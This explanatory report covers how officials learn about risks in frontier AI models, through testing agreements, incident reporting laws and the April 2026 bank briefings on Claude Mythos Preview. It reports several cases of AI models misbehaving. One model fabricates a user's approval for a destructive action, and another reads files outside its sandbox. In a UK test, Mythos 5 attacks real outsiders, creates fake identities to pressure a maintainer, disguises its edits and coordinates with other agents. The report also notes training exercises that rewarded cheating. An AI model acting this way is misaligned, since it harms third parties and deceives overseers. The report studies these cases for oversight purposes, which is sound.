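# How governments learn about risks in private AI models: informal warnings and formal reporting

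## What developers know about their models and how officials can find out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and test each one before selling access to it. Some of the tests measure abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments want to know the results because the systems at risk include banks, power grids and government networks. But the results belong to the company, so officials learn what a model can do only if someone passes the results on or if they can run their own tests.

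### What a security assessment contains

In a security assessment, a developer or an outside evaluator tests what a model could do in an attack and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures to keep the model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier, a second AI system that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, is a full public example. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, with looser safeguards.

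Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, to see what the underlying model could do. One test, ExploitBench, gives the model a flawed build of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and requires it to write a working attack. Mythos 5.1 gained the ability to execute any code in 222 of 410 runs. In another test, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla around an old version of Firefox, it wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for its predecessor. That test leaves out some of the browser's defences, which an attack would also have to get past to break into a real user's machine.

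Based on these scores, Anthropic judged that the model belonged in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, where a model gives meaningful technical help but large operations still need people. It added that the model was getting closer to the upper tier. OpenAI uses a different scale. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, OpenAI rated its GPT‑6 Astra model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An official needs the definitions and scores behind the two companies' labels to compare them.

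The second part is testing the safeguards. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The testers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is called universal if it works across many dangerous tasks and narrow if it works on only a few. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did get a complete working attack by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the dangerous steps. It is debatable whether that counts as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, and its policy allows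 the individual requests.

Finally, the developer keeps records of what people do with the model and what goes wrong during testing. Anthropic screens all Fable 5.1 traffic for hacking-related requests, so it sees attempted misuse that no outsider sees. It also monitors its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model worked around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, a destructive operation needed the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic also found that about half of its training exercises in operating a computer rewarded cheating or left openings for it, and it withdrew those exercises from future training.

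Even a long public document leaves things out. Before publication, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the section on the model's behaviour with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out two further observations of worrying behaviour that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that the observations came from outside partners and that it needed third-party approval to describe them. It regarded both as minor.

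### Why the developer knows first

Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house, and its staff saw the results before anyone else. A developer's head start can be short. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests, it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI chose to publish within a day of reaching that conclusion, four weeks before the model's release.

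Developers typically use a new model inside the company for weeks or months before releasing it publicly, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), though the exact length of this internal deployment is often unknown. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. A week after the announcement, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, described the news as something "you wake up to find" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026).

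Models used only inside a company are the hardest for outsiders to learn about. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors look for faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) pointed out that internal use produces none of these signals, and that regulators cannot reliably work out which internal systems exist or what they can do. The paper called the problem circular, because regulators need information to oversee these systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. It contrasted AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing.

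The same models may also carry more risk. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them access to private code and training systems that a customer's chatbot would not have. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and expect the gap between what developers and outsiders know to grow. They were writing after OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who governs their use.

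Developers learn about their models before officials do, but they can still miss problems. One of Anthropic's testing partners, not Anthropic, caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught other recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed. An official who hears only from the developer may therefore get an incomplete picture, even when the developer is candid.

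### The officials who want to know

Intelligence and cyber defence agencies want technical detail early, so that they can protect networks before attackers have the same tools. In the United States, these include the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs classified tests of models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which can direct civilian federal bodies to secure their systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order covers both offensive and defensive uses of advanced models, so a test result can interest the NSA as a description of a useful tool as well as a warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supplies threat intelligence and technical advice to other authorities, including the Bank of England.

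Finance ministries and central banks have a different concern, which is that many banks could stop operating at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for finding and reducing risks to the whole financial system (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026). In a letter of 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that supervisors are responding to frontier AI by asking individual firms how fast they can fix flaws and recover from an attack. The Bank is also adding AI scenarios to its stress tests, probably with more weight on the disruption of several firms at the same time. Bailey warned that even without an attack, a flood of newly found flaws would force banks to change their software faster, and hurried changes cause outages. In May, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, had advised firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences.

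Part of the work of technical testing bodies is to translate raw test results so that finance officials don't have to read them. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing. Companies take part voluntarily. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Its staff also write reports, briefings and memos for other parts of government, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. UK AISI has a similar role. It tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks, and Anthropic included that work in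 its own assessment of the model.

State emergency offices are a newer addition. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report what it calls a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report incidents. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (California Legislature, *Bill Text*). According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the aim is to track severe or high-risk events and deal with them in time. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a state office with limited authority can do much with such information unless it can share it.

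Legislators need less detail and usually get it later. They decide whether the voluntary arrangements are good enough, and they question the officials who run them. Bailey's July letter, for example, answered one sent two weeks earlier by Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He gave her the Bank's overall assessment but withheld what it knew about individual firms, because that information is confidential to supervisors.

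### Informal channels and formal reporting

Officials can hear about a risk through an informal channel, such as a phone call or private briefing, which involves no legal duty to report, fixed form or required record. For example, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launching GPT‑5.6. At the government's request, it then released the models first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI described these talks only as part of its "ongoing engagement".

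Formal reporting goes to a named authority under a rule that sets what a company must report, who must report it and by when. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a private briefing can easily contain more than a formal report. Some arrangements fall between formal and informal reporting. CAISI's testing agreements, for example, have written terms, but no law requires a company to sign one.

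Because the two labels hide so much, it helps to describe each exchange by eight features:

1. Who starts it. The developer may volunteer information, an official may ask for it, or a third party such as a customer or a competitor may raise the alarm.
2. Whether anyone has a duty to report. This may come from a law or a contract, or there may be none.
3. What triggers it: a planned release, a test score above some threshold, an accident, a date in the calendar.
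4. What the sender passes on. This can range from a verbal summary to full test records or access to the model itself.
5. Whether the recipient can check it. A testing body with access to the model can repeat an experiment. A minister on the telephone has to trust the caller.
6. Who else sees it, including other agencies, allied governments, the companies at risk and the public.
7. What record remains, since without one nobody can later establish who knew what, and when.
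8. What the developer can contest. If officials act on a claim about a model, the developer may or may not get to see the evidence and answer it first.

### An invented finding

Suppose a security consultant discovers a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a publicly available frontier model to write working attacks on several kinds of business software. She tells only the developer.

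Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. One reason it gave was that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe that severity to each other. The scale combines four factors: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak's rating can change even if the technique doesn't. The consultant's technique scores low on the last factor while she keeps it secret, and high once it is public. Its overall rating drops to 0 if other tools can already do everything it unlocks.

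On the first day, the people who know might include:

- the consultant, and any colleague or client she was working with;
- whoever handles incoming reports for the developer, for instance through a bug bounty programme, which takes reports of flaws from outside researchers;
- the developer's safeguards team, and soon its security chief, lawyers and senior managers;
- outside red-teamers whom the developer asks to reproduce the result;
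- staff at a partner company that sells access to the model or helps to judge how severe jailbreaks are;
- evaluators at CAISI or UK AISI, if they happen to be testing the same model;
- anyone who found the technique independently, including a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

The evaluators are the only people on that list who are officials of the country concerned, and they are there by luck. The consultant can show that the technique works, but an investigator would have to search the model's past traffic to find out whether someone else has already used it, and the developer holds most of those records.

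## Testing agreements with government evaluators in the United States and Britain

From October 2023 to January 2025, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest AI models in the United States to report on them to the federal government. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Since Biden's successor revoked the order, federal officials who want to examine a model have mostly depended on voluntary agreements with companies. Britain's testing body also depends on voluntary agreements.

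### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The order applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, what it called a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten national security. The company had to keep the government informed about:

- its training runs, and how it protected them from theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they were secured;
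- the results of its red-teaming, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A company can work out its computing needs before training starts, so it would have known in advance whether the duty applied. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

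In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to require these reports. That September, the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter whether they had passed the threshold or planned to within six months, and then to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department never finished the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

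While it lasted, the duty gave officials the results of tests that the companies had designed and run themselves, but it did not give them access to the models.

### The voluntary agreements

The US testing body outlasted the order. In August 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute, it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

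According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards (as it later did with the safeguards on Claude Fable 5) and do research with the companies. The announcement does not list the models a company must submit or mention any penalty for withholding one. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

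UK AISI has similar arrangements. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft announced on the same day as CAISI's new agreements. The British and American bodies also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

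### How a test runs

The developer first gives the evaluators access to the model. NIST reports that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The aim, as in Anthropic's own hacking tests, is to see what the underlying model could do. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI also switches off developers' cyber classifiers for some tests. In some cases its evaluators can read the model's full chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts or answers.

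The evaluators then set the model tasks. To test hacking ability, UK AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The model acts as an agent, taking many steps on its own to reach a goal such as finding a protected file. Its score depends partly on how much computing the evaluators pay for. UK AISI found that raising the usual computing limits changes both how capable models appear in tests and how fast they seem to be improving. Two organisations can therefore get different results from the same model without either making a mistake.

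Some of this work takes place in classified settings. The US Department of Commerce assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the agreements of May 2026 also support classified testing. Classified testing could let evaluators compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. The NSA runs a separate programme of classified tests of hacking ability.

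Other parts of government can take part in the tests. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback. Developers learn what the evaluators found and can act on it. In September 2025, NIST reported that CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in OpenAI and Anthropic systems that year, and that both companies had then published accounts of the improvements they made. The public has no right to see the evaluators' findings, and NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 is not broken down by company or result.

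A company can also decline to take part. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), drawing on reporting by the *Financial Times*, wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute in this way. Only American organisations had access to the model at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. That may explain the decision, though Jones reported no explanation from the company. The British government replied only that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week. It had access to Mythos 5.1 by October, when it published results on the model, but by then the model had been in use for weeks and the institute had missed the chance to warn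 anyone before release.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. It named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the pause was to last while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Officials were also increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

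Some results may be worth keeping secret, since a detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and for what. But by the time of the order, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already publicly described the model as a step up from earlier frontier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

Members of both parties in Congress objected. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help later researchers, and noted that the new executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In August, Representative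 Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify both the ban on publishing and the removal of the agreement documents. Khanna (2026) also asked why the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders, Chris Fall and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had served for four days.

The pause has not covered everything. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three models that came out after June: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, jointly with UK AISI, Kimi K3. All three come from Chinese companies. CAISI's assessments from the year before the order were also of Chinese models, made by DeepSeek. The center also still publishes guidance on methods. In November it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model.

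The order still seems to be in force for American models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In the spring, Lutnick had reportedly invited those two men to help run the center. If so, one of the officials who ordered the halt now also helps manage the people whose work it covers.

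As a result, Americans without government access can learn more about some American models from British officials than from their own government. UK AISI published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and on GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The British test that went wrong

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It did 122 runs across seven models, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. They had also connected the agents to the open internet so the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Both choices were common in the field, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

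On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff checked the agent's activity and found Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly questioned the change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to get other people and their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering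 to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The report also described how the institute itself had contributed. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, so the alert came from general network security. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These failings don't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge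 properly. The institute said it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. Anthropic said in a statement that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

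### Replaying the incident

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real people. During the incident, it had called them "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for UK AISI by replaying the events (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

Agents on long tasks regularly summarize their work so far because they can only process a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulated internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

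After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would hurt a real person, yet it kept attacking. With 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. They noted that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the original task rather than in a summary, so this is a somewhat unusual test of obedience. But a model can evidently describe the facts correctly in an interview and still act against them.

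Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked after stating that the attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question, because just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between words and behaviour when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

They also looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave. In one example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the view that the target was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues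 therefore think Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusion.

To find out how common the behaviour is, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted it. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, it mostly noted practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, whereas the newer Anthropic models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

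The experiment can't establish that Anthropic had fixed the problem in its later models, because they may have behaved well on the suspicion that they were being tested. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of samples that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and the later Anthropic models suspected this much more often. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of samples it wrote that its tools were returning fake results.

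### What Anthropic replied, and what the institute could not see

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as the institute. The analysis confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and that these had affected real people and organisations. It also reported that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does as standard, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release.

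By then Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It did so on 30 July, two days after the British alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet by accident, because of an error in an outside evaluator's test environment. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic investigated one of the incidents and found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning towards treating its targets as simulated. They also cite Anthropic's view that its system for reviewing models' past activity would probably not have flagged that case, because the model's own notes made its actions look justified. A developer that relies on such monitoring could miss the behaviour and therefore fail to report it.

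In this case, UK AISI held the full records of the runs and Anthropic needed its permission to study them, which partly reversed the usual roles of government and company. The two agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group would see versions without sensitive details. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts for a separate review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models and investigates incidents.

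The institute still could not establish why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Its researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, and that lessons about good conduct carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult work. They could not check this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

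## The briefings on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: how finance officials and banks were told

In late March 2026, an error in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The draft described it as the first of a wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. On the same day, the US Treasury secretary called in the heads of some of the country's largest banks to discuss it, though no law had required Anthropic to tell him anything about the model.

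### What Anthropic had found

Anthropic published its technical findings with the announcement. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

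Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. It turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to develop an attack overnight and had a complete one by morning. The model's ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training in hacking. Other developers were pursuing the same kinds of improvements.

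Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes (digital fingerprints) of the withheld documents so that readers could later confirm what Anthropic had at the time. It also had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

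Later evidence mostly supported the company's claims. Epoch AI, a research group, compared results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing attacks. But according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, UK AISI found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. That limit matters for banks, which spend heavily on defending their networks.

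### Who in Washington knew before 7 April

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch on how the model could help both attackers and defenders. It named CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An unnamed source gave Reuters a similar account, adding that Anthropic had also briefed important companies. Neither account gives the dates of the briefings or the names of the officials. Anthropic had offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether anyone had accepted.

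The White House also received a briefing. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that it left Vice President JD Vance increasingly concerned, and that he told the heads of the main AI companies on a conference call that they all needed to work together. Varghese (2026), in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, relayed a CNBC report that the call took place a week before the release, and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The participants included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the heads of the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* also lists Elon Musk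 as a participant.

According to CNBC, Bessent spoke with Anthropic's chief executive about a week before he summoned the banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that the bank meeting was "undoubtedly" a reflection of Anthropic's talks with the government. The dates are consistent with this, but the firm was relying on news reports and Anthropic's announcements. The published accounts don't establish who first briefed Bessent, or whether he warned the banks at Anthropic's request or on his own initiative.

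### The meeting at the Treasury

Most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest lenders. Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered them at the Treasury at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which broke the story two days later.

Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on the record, saying on Fox News that Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury, along with Powell, and "went through the cyber risks" (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), carrying a Reuters report). The Treasury did not respond to reporters, and the Federal Reserve and the banks declined to comment.

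Everything else about the meeting comes from people who would not give their names. Bloomberg's sources said that these five chief executives had been summoned, and Reuters later repeated Bloomberg's report that all five were present:

- Jane Fraser of Citigroup
- Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley
- Brian Moynihan of Bank of America
- Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo
- David Solomon of Goldman Sachs

Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend the meeting. CNBC also confirmed the meeting through its own sources (MPA, *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*). One of those sources said the executives were invited while together at a dinner early that week (OODA Loop).

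According to these sources, Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. None of the accounts mentions them describing a particular flaw in a bank's software, and Anthropic's published examples did not include one. The closest example was a browser attack that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Anthropic had published a long technical account that same day, so the executives may have learned little at the Treasury that their security staff could not have read themselves. But a chief executive would have found it hard to leave the matter to security staff after a summons from both Bessent and Powell.

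Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", which sounds like a commitment to the government. Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision, meant to give defenders time to fix their systems before similar models became widely available. Both accounts could be true, but who could end the delay depends on whether Anthropic had made such a commitment.

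### Why the Treasury took the lead

The Treasury coordinates the federal government's work with the financial industry on security, and it can bring bank chiefs to a meeting without using any legal power. Powell's Federal Reserve has a network of bank examiners who know how the lenders operate. Regulators class all the banks at the meeting as important to the whole financial system, and some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence was a sign that the matter posed a risk to that system.

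Bank supervisors can examine a bank's defences, make it hold capital against losses from cyberattacks and require it to report incidents. These powers come from banking law, and AI developers are not banks. US supervisors can also examine some services that outside firms perform for banks, under the Bank Service Company Act, but that gave them no obvious right to see the test results of an unreleased model that hardly any bank was using.

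European supervisors had the same difficulty. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act provides for simulated attacks on banks, and the European Central Bank can require a bank to test itself and fix what it finds. But as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out, the law does not oblige supervisors to secure access to the tools for such tests, and Anthropic was limiting the best one to a small group. To get around the problem in Britain, Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and a Treasury-appointed adviser, suggested in July that the government designate AI companies as "critical" suppliers to finance, which would bring them within the financial regulators' remit. According to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Britain had announced that status for four US cloud companies the week before.

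### Project Glasswing

Companies that used the model learned far more about it than the bank chiefs could have learned in a meeting. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and promises up to $100 million in free use of the model. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. It could therefore test its own systems with the model from the start, even though Dimon, who ran the bank, had missed the Treasury meeting.

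More than 40 other organisations had access. By May, according to TheWrap, these included Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, four of the five banks whose chiefs had reportedly gone to the Treasury. That month, Reuters reported that large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged (Insurance Journal (2026)).

According to Anthropic, after a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software, and together the partners had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Each partner knew about its own software, while Anthropic had a view across many partners and also knew of the flaws its own researchers had found in software used by everyone else. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by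 Platformer, said that a private company now had powerful attacks on almost every software project anyone had heard of.

Anthropic's publication commitments did not give finance ministries outside the programme early notice of the flaws that mattered most to their banks. The company reported flaws to the software's maintainers and planned to publish details no later than 135 days after each report. It also promised a public report on the project's lessons within 90 days.

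Anthropic also kept the group small to keep the model away from attackers, but this did not entirely work. Bloomberg reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor. US officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, citing security (Tangermann, in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*), and reportedly asked the company to pause. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations after several weeks of work with partners and the US government (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). By then, officials who had first heard about the model from Anthropic had gained some say over who else could use it.

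### Finance authorities abroad

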